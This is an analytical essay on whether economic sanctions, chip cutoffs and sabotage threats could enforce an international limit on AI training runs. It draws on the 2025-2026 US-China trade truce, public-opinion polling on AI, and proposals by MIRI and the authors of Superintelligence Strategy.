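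Taiwan could also narrow its threat by withholding chips only from the company that had broken the limit. Other American companies might rent computing power to the violator, so the restriction would have to cover data centers that served it. Licenses under the American remote-access rule similarly depend on who uses the chips as well as who buys them. Taiwan would keep most of its sales, although Washington might retaliate as if the sanction covered the whole United States.

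Chips have one advantage over other goods that a sender might withhold. Losing them hurts the target's economy, and it also makes the prohibited training less valuable, because the violator has less hardware to finish the model or run it. If d is the value that the violation loses in this way, the target complies when

$$p\,(c_T + d) > v$$

Suppose sanctions are 90 percent likely, the cutoff costs the target 6 and the violation is worth 7 to it. The expected loss is 5.4, so the target goes ahead. If the cutoff also reduces the value of the violation by 2, the expected loss rises to 7.2 and the target complies. A ban on an equally irreplaceable good that AI developers don't use would have to cost the target about 8 to have the same effect. But this reduction in the violation's value, d, is smaller once the target has installed the chips for the training run, because a cutoff can then only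 limit how many people use the model and delay the next one.

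## Mutual dependence under strain: the United States and China, 2025 and 2026

China answered American chip controls by withholding minerals, which showed that even a narrow sanction can start a dispute that hurts both sides. The conflict escalated in 2025, when each country taxed or withheld goods the other needed. Each then withdrew some of its measures in a series of truces, the latest of which runs until January 2027.

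### What each side holds

Economic hostage-taking means using another country's dependence on your goods or markets as a guarantee of its behavior. Medieval kings sometimes guaranteed a treaty in a similar way, by exchanging sons, so that a king who broke the treaty put his own child in danger. The United States and China each depend on the other. China relies on the United States for advanced chips, chip-design software, aircraft parts and a huge consumer market. The United States relies on China for refined rare earths and other minerals, and to buy a large share of the American soybean crop.

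Suppose a sanction would bring the sender a benefit of 4 and cost it 1 in lost sales. If the target retaliated, the sender would lose another 6. With a probability r of retaliation, the sender gains by acting only if

$$4 > 1 + 6r$$

so it holds back once it thinks retaliation is at least 50 percent likely. The target is usually in the same position with its own sanctions. Both sides can stay safe this way for years, but only while each believes the other would retaliate. A hostage also loses value when its holder harms it, because American buyers who lost a Chinese mineral would look for other sources.

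Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, explain how a state comes to hold something this valuable. Economic networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can use that authority. It can then gather information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others access to it, which they call the chokepoint effect. They tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send payment instructions.

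Rare earths fit this account well. Mines outside China have long sent ore there for processing, which made Chinese refineries the hub. Export licensing gives Beijing the institution it needs to use that position. Beijing can refuse a license, and it can learn from applications who uses each material and for what. Farrell and Newman warn that overusing such power is dangerous because targets respond by looking for ways around the hub.

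### A threat that leaves something to chance

A complete break between the United States and China would harm each country far more than losing most of their disputes would, so a threat to make that break over one of them is not believable. Schelling studied the same problem with nuclear weapons. No sane government would deliberately accept a loss of 100 to win something worth 5, but it might accept a 4 percent risk of that loss, because the expected loss is only 4.

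In the table, each side would lose 100 in a disaster. If the target gives way, the sender gains 5 and the target loses 3.

| Chance of disaster | Average loss to each side | Would the sender run this risk? | Would the target give way to avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | No | Yes, if it believed the threat |
| 6% | 6 | No | Yes, if it believed the threat |
| 4% | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 2 | Yes | No |

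Only a risk between 3 and 5 percent works here. If the target would lose 6 by giving way, no level of risk would work, because any risk large enough to make the target give way would be too large for the sender to accept. The side that cares more about the dispute therefore has the advantage in brinkmanship.

The sender also can't keep the final decision for itself. If it could still choose at the last moment, it would choose to avoid the disaster, and the target knows this. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) describes brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control", using the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as its example. On October 22, before President Kennedy announced his blockade, Soviet leaders decided not to let the crisis lead to war. But five days later, air defenses in Cuba shot down an American spy plane. Both leaders wanted to avoid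 a war but couldn't be sure they would.

At a risk of 4 percent a week, the cumulative chance of disaster reaches about a third after ten weeks and about half after seventeen, so the sender needs a target that can comply quickly.

### Why a trade war is slower

A government can't fight 4 percent of a nuclear war, so Schelling made the threat smaller by threatening a chance of war instead. Trade is easier to divide, and a government that wants to impose a loss of 4 can usually find a tariff or license requirement of about that size and impose it with certainty. It then has less need for brinkmanship, and it can watch the damage build up over weeks as companies use up their inventories.

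A government can lift a tariff overnight, but customers who have found other suppliers may not come back.

The element of chance comes mainly from the people who carry out the measures. A ministry may order a licensing office to review every shipment of magnets, but a cautious or overworked office can hold back more than the ministry intended. Companies that fear a shortage buy extra and make it worse. On the American side, several agencies can restrict trade with China, and one may do so while another is negotiating. The other government then has to guess whether a restriction is a deliberate escalation or an office's routine work. A mistake would probably lead to a larger trade war than anyone planned, but both governments would have time to stop.

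### April to July 2025

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced a 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 percent he had added earlier that year. China announced a matching tariff two days later and began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earths. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China also barred exporters from sending dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organizations. It put another 11 on its "unreliable entity list", which prohibited them from trading with China or making new investments there.

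On April 7, Trump made an unusually clear threat to add another 50 percent tariff if China did not withdraw its 34 percent tariff by the next day. China refused, and Trump carried out the threat. Within days the additional tariffs had reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones. China then announced that it would ignore any further increases, since American goods could no longer sell in China at those prices.

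Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether it believed Trump's threat of April 7. It may have expected him to back down, or it may have believed him and thought that giving in to a one-day ultimatum would be worse than facing the tariffs. Either way, the threat did not produce the concession Trump demanded, even though he was willing to carry it out. Tariffs then rose so high that threatening to raise them further gave neither side much leverage.

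The rare-earth licenses worked more slowly and probably more effectively. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of magnets. Rare earths make up a tiny part of a car's cost, but the company couldn't finish its cars without them.

Negotiators met in Geneva and announced a truce on May 12. Both countries cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points, to 30 percent on Chinese goods and 10 percent on American ones. Each kept 10 points of its original 34 percent tariff and suspended the other 24 for 90 days, and that suspension is still part of the truce today. Trump had demanded that China withdraw its tariff first, but he settled for both countries withdrawing theirs together.

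The licensing requirement stayed, and American officials soon complained that China was approving exports too slowly. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Beijing had ordered the delay or the licensing office was struggling with the applications. Washington retaliated in late May by restricting chip-design software, among other things. After further talks in London in June, China promised to approve more rare-earth exports and the United States lifted the software restriction. In the tariff dispute, China had obtained an American cut as large as its own. In the licensing dispute, it also got Washington to drop a new technology control, and it kept the licensing system.

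### The autumn round and Busan

In August the two governments extended the truce to November 10. On September 30 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. American officials could present the rule as closing a loophole, but China's Commerce Ministry treated it as a new attack during the truce.

China answered on October 9 with its widest mineral controls so far. The new rules covered five more rare earths, some processing equipment and technology, and some battery materials, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also claimed control for the first time over goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths, a technique the United States had long used on semiconductors.

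The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from November 1. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 2.7 percent that day. A week later Trump told an interviewer that a tariff that high was "not sustainable". This gave China very strong evidence that he doubted his own threat. But he had carried out an equally extreme threat in April, so Beijing could not be sure that he wouldn't impose the new tariff for a few weeks.

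Negotiators settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and President Xi Jinping confirmed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. China suspended the October controls for a year and later did the same with its 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, dropped the 100 percent threat and halved the older 20 percent tariff. Both countries suspended special fees on each other's ships. China also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year, after importing none in September.

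Both sides made concessions, but not equal ones. The Affiliates Rule was already in force and the 20 percent tariff was bringing in revenue, while many of China's October controls had not yet taken effect. China also kept its licensing of the first seven rare earths, including those used in the strongest magnets. It had won American concessions partly by trading away measures that were only three weeks old. This gives both governments an awkward incentive to announce new restrictions shortly before a summit so that they can bargain with them.

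### Listings and summits in 2026

The truce held through Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In June the Pentagon labeled several leading Chinese technology companies as linked to China's military. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*, reports that on June 22 China retaliated by banning dual-use exports to ten American companies and excluding 46 from government procurement. The ban also applied to anyone abroad who tried to pass Chinese goods on to those ten companies.

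Two of the ten were MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build an American supply of rare earths and magnets. Listing them was shrewd if China wanted to slow the companies that could end American dependence. Neither side attached a demand to its listings, so this was a round of reprisals rather than coercion. Neither gave way, and the truce continued.

Xi visited Washington in September. On September 23, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that both sides would extend the truce from November 10 to January 10, 2027. He said China was keeping its soybean promise but buying too little of other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*, to lower tariffs on some goods. They made no progress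 on the mineral restrictions, which were still disrupting military and commercial supply chains a month later, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*.

Both governments put the extension into law around November 9. Six days later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so the licensing office was not acting alone. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened unspecified countermeasures.

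China could have carried out that threat simply by letting its suspension of the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire as scheduled on November 27. Instead, it extended the suspension on November 24. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted, but might still act later.

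The United States imposed a restriction despite the risk of retaliation, and China has not yet retaliated. Washington may have judged correctly that Beijing would rather keep the truce than retaliate against the rule. Xi has reasons to want calm, including the 2027 Communist Party congress, where he is expected to seek a fourth term. But Chinese officials may be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule before deciding how much to retaliate.

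The truce has not restored normal trade. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the 2025 escalation. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says in the article that China has learned to keep its promises "step by step". Holding back some of what it promised gives Beijing leverage if Washington becomes tougher. It also gives American officials a reason to doubt that further concessions would restore the shipments.

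### When the suspensions end

News reports gave different end dates for China's suspension of mineral controls because China has suspended two separate sets of them. On November 9 it extended the suspension of the October 2025 controls, and on November 24 it extended the suspension of the 2024 ban. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) opens with an extension "through 2027" but later gives January 27, while other reports used January 10.

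Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) gives the exact period for the 2024 ban, November 28 to January 27. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) lists the dates for most of the other measures. Both articles come from Chinese state media, but they report official notices, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security's notice *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) confirms the date for the Affiliates Rule.

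| Measure | Country | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
| Additional 24 percent tariff | China | January 10, 2027 |
| October 2025 controls on rare earths and battery materials | China | January 10, 2027 |
| Restrictions on the 16 and 11 American organizations listed in April 2025 | China | January 10, 2027 |
| Affiliates Rule | United States | January 10, 2027 |
| Port fees and related shipping measures | Both | January 9 (United States) and 10 (China), 2027 |
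| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | China | January 27, 2027 |
| Licensing of seven rare earths since April 2025 | China | Never suspended |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | China | Never suspended |

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at a summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, where analysts expect them to discuss another extension. If they don't agree on one, most of the measures will return without any further decision. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) calls this an "automatic snapback".

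Ordinarily, a government that wants to punish a violation must announce a sanction and take the blame for its cost. When a suspension is due to expire, the government can punish the violation by letting the deadline pass, and it has to act only if it wants to keep the truce. This makes the threat easier to believe, although little is left to chance, because either government can extend its own suspensions with a short notice.

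The members of an AI agreement could borrow this arrangement. They could adopt severe sanctions in advance, suspend them for a few months at a time, and renew the suspension only after inspectors reported that everyone had obeyed the limit. A member that was reluctant to punish the United States or China would then have to vote openly to excuse the violation. But an unrelated quarrel could block a renewal, and the sanctions would then take effect against a country that had obeyed the limit.

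### Deterrence, retreat or a pause

Fear of retaliation seems to deter the United States and China from taking their most harmful measures, but not smaller ones. Since Busan, neither has brought back the tariffs of April 2025 or its widest export controls, but the Pentagon still issued its listings in June, and the chip rule followed in November. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told The Straits Times that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch". Some observers think this mutual deterrence is stable, but both sides have to renew the truce every two months, which suggests that it is not very stable.

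Others see an American retreat. Washington cut its 145 percent tariff without getting the concession it had demanded, then gave up the software restriction and suspended the Affiliates Rule. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to force Washington to back down. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the United States has gained nothing strategically.

This is a fair description of several episodes in 2025, but it omits China's concessions. China also cut its tariffs and suspended its October controls, and it has bought soybeans and aircraft. Washington might have cut a 145 percent tariff anyway, because American importers were paying it. Above all, China's pressure mostly reversed new American measures. The main controls on advanced chips remained in place, although the administration loosened some and, in November 2026, tightened others again. Drezner's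 model predicts only minor concessions between adversaries that would both lose heavily from a deadlock.

Both countries could also be using the truce to become less dependent on each other. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials and guaranteed the company a minimum price. China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth in 2025, while its total exports still grew. Chinese companies are also working to replace American chips.

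The pause is the most convincing of the three readings because it explains why both sides keep agreeing to short extensions without settling anything. Deterrence explains why neither has ended the pause yet. New refineries and chip factories take years to build, and the American mineral shortage shows that Washington is not ready for another full trade war.

If this reading is right, the truce will weaken as the two countries prepare. In the example at the start of this section, the sender lost 6 from retaliation and held back if it thought retaliation likely. If it reduced that loss to less than 3, it would impose the sanction even if retaliation were certain. A target that prepares also loses less from the sanction, so if both sides prepare, a threat could become more credible and less effective. Much depends on which country prepares faster. If the United States replaced Chinese minerals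 before China replaced American chips, an American threat over a prohibited training run would become more credible without losing much of its force. China's threats against the United States, which are among the few that any country could make against it, would lose force.

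## How the perceived stakes of AI change the willingness to bear costs

Preparation can lower what a sanction costs the sender, but a government might also accept a high cost if it thinks the violation is dangerous enough. The United States gave up its grain embargo and its threat to revoke China's favorable trade status when most Americans had little to fear from the Soviet war in Afghanistan or from Chinese prisons. A prohibited training run might frighten them more. But the violator may also value advanced AI more than the Soviet Union valued a pipeline, and so be willing to endure harsher sanctions to get it.

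### What people would pay to punish another country

*Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support* (Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson 2017) tested how Americans weigh a sanction's costs against its results. In January 2015 the researchers recruited 1,738 people online and asked each to rate proposed sanctions in three invented cases, in which a country had either attacked a minority at home or invaded a neighbor. The researchers randomly varied how many American jobs the sanctions would eliminate, how much they would hurt the target and what they would achieve.

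| Change in the proposed sanctions | Effect on support (nine-point scale) |
|---|---|
| American jobs lost rise from 100 to 10,000 | −0.9 |
| Sanctions become likely to deter the target from doing it again | +1.2 |
| Immediate progress goes from imperceptible to meaningful | +0.6 |
| Harm to the target goes from imperceptible to severe | Up to +0.5 |
| Sanctions might deter other countries too | +0.33 |

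The prospect of preventing a repeat offense raised support for sanctions by more than the loss of 10,000 jobs reduced it. This favors an agreement whose members expect many small violations. But if the first major violation might also be the last, voters would have to value stopping the training run itself, and the prospect of immediate results raised support only half as much. The two effects are hard to compare, however, because the survey described the long-term results in stronger words.

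Support was nearly the same whether the country had attacked its own people or a neighbor. Neither attack threatened the United States directly, so the experiment can't show how much a direct threat would raise support.

Ten thousand jobs is also a small loss in a country as large as the United States, and most respondents could assume that the jobs would be someone else's. People are less willing to accept costs that they would bear themselves. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71 percent of Americans favored economic and diplomatic sanctions on China in a crisis over Taiwan. But in an experiment about the same kind of crisis, the political scientist Musgrave found Americans unwilling to bear any economic burden. In a separate experiment on Russia, they were willing to pay more if the sanctions were likely to succeed, but as the price rose, support fell substantially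 and they gave moral reasons less often.

The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a similar gap in attitudes toward companies that stayed in Russia. Sixty-one percent of respondents agreed that a company should cut its ties to Russia whatever the consequences. Sixty-six percent would punish a company that refused if punishing it cost them nothing, but this willingness depended strongly on the personal cost.

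People will sometimes tolerate the costs of sanctions. In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans in one survey said they would accept paying an average of about €30 a month more for energy, roughly a tenth of what they were spending, in return for sanctions. They were living near a war that had been in the news every day. An AI violation would probably be much harder to picture, at least until something went wrong.

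Other governments care how a dispute starts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that interest in joining sanctions on China would disappear quickly if Taiwan seemed to have provoked the crisis. Officials and experts in Singapore, India and Germany also disliked the idea of sanctioning China in advance as a deterrent. An AI coalition would therefore need convincing evidence of a violation, and would find it easier to agree on a conditional threat than on early sanctions.

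### Whether voters would punish a leader for backing down

Voters can make a threat credible by punishing a leader who doesn't carry it out. In experiments for *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president deciding how to respond when one country invaded another. They disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out from the beginning.

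The president in Tomz's experiment threatened to send troops, and backing down saved no one any money. With an embargo, voters who dislike a broken promise may dislike higher prices more. In an earlier example, a leader who would gain 4 and lose 6 by imposing sanctions would do so only if they expected a penalty of more than 2 for backing down. If the leader would also lose 3 in support over higher prices, the penalty would have to be more than 5.

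Americans don't seem to object to coercing allies. *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,502 Americans, found strong support for imposing sanctions on uncooperative allies and cutting their military aid. In Drezner's model, governments are expected to avoid such disputes because they value the lost trade, which voters may not consider unless someone mentions it. *US Public and Economic Coercion* describes a planned experiment on what Americans would pay to coerce China and Canada. Its results would show whether voters, like the governments in Drezner's model, accept higher costs to coerce a rival than to coerce an ally.

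### What polls about AI can predict

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

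Many poll respondents accept a trade-off when the question states one. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead.

These answers are weak evidence of willingness to bear the costs of an embargo. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64 percent of Americans hold this view, and for them slower development is a benefit. Agreeing to risk the lead over China is also not much of a sacrifice for people who believe their country has already lost it. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 percent thought China was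 ahead, while only 12 percent thought the United States was.

The share of people who consider American leadership in AI important also depends on how pollsters ask about it. Pew found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important, while RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a clear majority. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about 80 percent thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly less than half thought so about competing with China.

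In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for banning a local data center depended on the alternative. Fifty-seven percent of likely voters would ban it if the only other choice was to build it without AI rules, but only 38 percent would if the alternative was a data center with mandatory safeguards. Support for an embargo would probably fall in the same way, because opponents would offer milder alternatives. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, also found that 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats supported export controls on AI. Of these results, this is the closest to support for a sanction, but most of those voters would never notice what the controls cost.

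The polls are a better guide to what a leader can safely announce than to how long the public will tolerate the costs. They also don't determine policy. In October 2026, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but he continued to resist slowing it down.

### Higher stakes on both sides

When a government thinks a violation is more dangerous, its benefit from enforcing the agreement, R, rises and its threat becomes easier to believe. But if the violator thinks the prohibited model is more valuable, its gain from violating, v, also rises. A target that would lose 10 under sanctions needs to face at least a 40 percent chance of sanctions to comply when v is 4, and at least an 80 percent chance when v is 8.

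The table shows what happens when the stakes double for both sides. At the original stakes, the violation is worth 4 and the target thinks R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. At the doubled stakes, the violation is worth 8 and the range for R is 0 to 20. The moderate sanction costs the target 10 and the sender 5, while the broad embargo costs the target 20 and the sender 9.

| Stakes | Value of the violation | Expected loss from moderate sanction | Expected loss from broad embargo |
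|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 4 | 5 (complies) | 2 |
| Double | 8 | 7.5 | 11 (complies) |
| Triple | 12 | 8.3 | 14 (complies) |
| Quadruple | 16 | 8.8 | 15.5 |

The moderate sanction works only in the second row. At half the stakes, the target doesn't believe the sender would accept a loss of 5 to impose it. At double the stakes, the target thinks sanctions are 75 percent likely but goes ahead anyway, because the violation is worth more than the expected loss.

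The broad embargo is nearly useless at the original stakes but becomes the better threat once they double. A coalition that expected AI to become more important would therefore need to prepare a harsher and more credible sanction. Even the embargo fails at four times the original stakes, and once the violation is worth more than 20, making the threat more credible can't help.

The effect of higher stakes depends on who perceives them. If only the target thinks the stakes have doubled, the moderate sanction fails because the target still sees a 50 percent chance that it will be imposed. If only the sender thinks so, and the target knows this, that chance rises to 75 percent while the violation is still worth only 4, so the target clearly prefers to comply.

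### Three beliefs about advanced AI

A government's estimate of these stakes depends on what it thinks advanced AI is.

| Belief about the prohibited training | Target's gain from violating | Sender's benefit from enforcing | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives the leader a lasting advantage | Very large | Very large for a rival | Credible but probably too weak |
| It endangers everyone, including the violator | Small or negative | Very large | Credible and seldom needed |
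| It is part of an ordinary industry | Moderate | Small | A costly threat isn't credible, but a cheap one might work |

If both the United States and China hold the first belief, each has good reason to stop the other and equally good reason to cheat. Each would also suspect that the other's sanctions were an attempt to win the race. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands couldn't win it, and would probably prefer a win by their American ally to a win by China. They would gain little by sanctioning the United States unless they thought the training was dangerous no matter who did it.

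The second belief can remove the need for a threat. Suppose a government would gain 8 from a prohibited run, but would lose 10 if sanctioned and 100 if the system escaped human control.

| Government's estimate of the chance of disaster | Net value of the run | Chance of sanctions needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 80% |
| 2% | 6 | 60% |
| 4% | 4 | 40% |
| 8% | 0 | No threat needed |

Convincing this government that the chance of disaster is 4 percent rather than zero would halve the chance of sanctions needed to deter it. Doubling the harm from the sanctions would have the same effect but would probably cost much more. Sharing research on the risks with the potential violator could therefore partly substitute for an embargo, though the violator might dismiss the warning if it came from a rival that wanted it to stop.

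A government that fears a disaster may still go ahead if it thinks a rival is secretly training a similar system. In the last row of the table, the training run is worth nothing because it adds 8 percentage points of risk. If the government thinks a rival is 75 percent likely to create the same danger anyway, and that a second system would not increase that danger, its own run adds only 2 points. The run is then worth 6, and deterring it requires a 60 percent chance of sanctions. If inspections ruled out secret projects, the government would again hold back out of fear of a disaster.

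Under the third belief, an AI agreement resembles a trade or environmental treaty. The target would gain some sales by violating it, and the other members wouldn't give up their main supplier of chips or models to stop the violation. They might impose a fine or a small tariff instead, as governments often do in trade disputes.

### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

Trump's statements support all three beliefs at different times. Pew quotes him saying that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and Ortutay and Sanders report that he opposes slowing down because China might gain an advantage. Both fit the first belief. The Associated Press reports that in September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", which suggests that at the time he saw little risk to include in the second table.

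Trump sounded more concerned in November, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen. He said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trump told other foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

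The words used in Shenzhen fit the second belief, since human control matters to a country whether or not it is ahead. But neither government gave up anything by using them. Clinton's 1993 order on China's trade status contained conditions and a deadline, and he still abandoned it. The phrase "joint guardrails" doesn't specify what either country would stop doing, so nobody could yet accuse either of a violation.

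China's position is also ambiguous. In July 2025 its premier proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. This could reflect a real fear of losing control of AI, or a wish to write the rules for an industry in which China exports open models. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, see it as an attempt to slow the United States while China catches up. A government with any of these motives would probably make the same proposal, so the proposal alone doesn't show how much Beijing would sacrifice to enforce a limit, or to break one.

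### Sanctions as a first step

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, starts from the second belief and argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, 10<sup>24</sup> operations in its example, and monitor runs above a hundredth of that amount.

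Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would keep states outside the agreement from building up enough hardware to develop superintelligence. If one tried anyway, the members would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project. In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says the steps after sanctions would be cyberattacks on the project and then seizing or disabling its hardware. The same steps would apply to members. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralize its large chip clusters.

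Sanctions are most plausible here against a small state that needs chips from the coalition. The team offers North Korea and Iran as precedents. Both were much weaker than the states threatening them, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the coalition would lose one of its two leaders and have to sanction it with the other's help. The team expects that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Such a state would care little about trade losses a year later.

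*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on sabotage much more than on sanctions. It argues that the major powers already deter each other through what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, probably with cyberattacks at first and possibly by attacking its data centers. The paper also proposes controls on AI chips, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors.

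Sabotage affects a different part of the target's decision, because it can take away the gain from a violation. Suppose a finished model would be worth 15 and cost 3 to train. This net gain of 12 is too large for sanctions costing 10 to deter alone. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the run after the government has paid for it, the expected gain is

$$15(1-s)-3$$

Sabotage alone deters the run only if s is above 80 percent. If the target also thinks sanctions are 80 percent likely, it expects to lose 8 to them, and s needs to be only about 27 percent. So sanctions that are too weak to deter the run on their own could still let a coalition rely less on sabotage.

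Reducing sabotage matters because sabotage can start a war, especially if it involves attacking a data center in a country with nuclear weapons. A government under sanctions has time to negotiate, while one whose data center has been attacked may think it has to respond at once. But a sanctioned violator also knows that its rivals have found the project, and it may use the time to hide or protect its chips. A coalition that intended to use both sanctions and sabotage would have to decide how long it could risk waiting between them.

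### Critics who expect cheating and no enforcement

Dodge, a defense scholar, and Hochberg, a physicist who founded several chip companies, argue that any AI treaty would bind only the side that obeys its own laws. They expect China to cheat and the other members to tolerate it. Their main historical example is the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German arms after the First World War. The other signatories knew Germany was breaking it but lacked the political will to act. They also think inspection would be nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

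They would instead deny China advanced chips, cloud access, software and expertise, and press American allies to do the same. This approach wouldn't depend on China keeping a promise, but it would leave China nothing to gain by complying. They also want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible, which would make it the country most likely to violate any limit others tried to set.

The objection about inspection is only partly convincing. Dodge and Hochberg want to control even the chips already in circulation, and a government able to do that could also find much of the hardware a large training run needs. But knowing where chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing, so the MIRI draft would place inspectors in the data centers. Cheating might also begin below the national level. When China set out to reduce air pollution after 2013, local officials underreported emissions and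 disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. If one city and an AI company it favors cheated in a similar way, sanctions on the whole country would be a clumsy response.

The doubt about enforcement has better support. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites but can't punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Such sanctions worked to some extent against Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in return for relief, though the United States left the deal three years later.

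The United States responded more mildly when Russia stopped complying with New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the two countries. Russia had stopped allowing inspections by August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Washington revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but it had few economic threats left because it was already sanctioning Russia over Ukraine. Even so, both countries said they would stay within the treaty's limits on warheads. One plausible reason is that each could have answered the other's buildup with its own.

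The United States and China could each make the same threat, to resume training if the other did. If both thought AI would give the leader a lasting advantage, this threat would be easy to believe, because the injured side would want to resume anyway and wouldn't have to give up any trade. But if they thought the training endangered everyone, carrying out the threat would add to the danger the agreement was supposed to prevent. An embargo would be expensive, but it wouldn't require the country imposing it to train a dangerous model.
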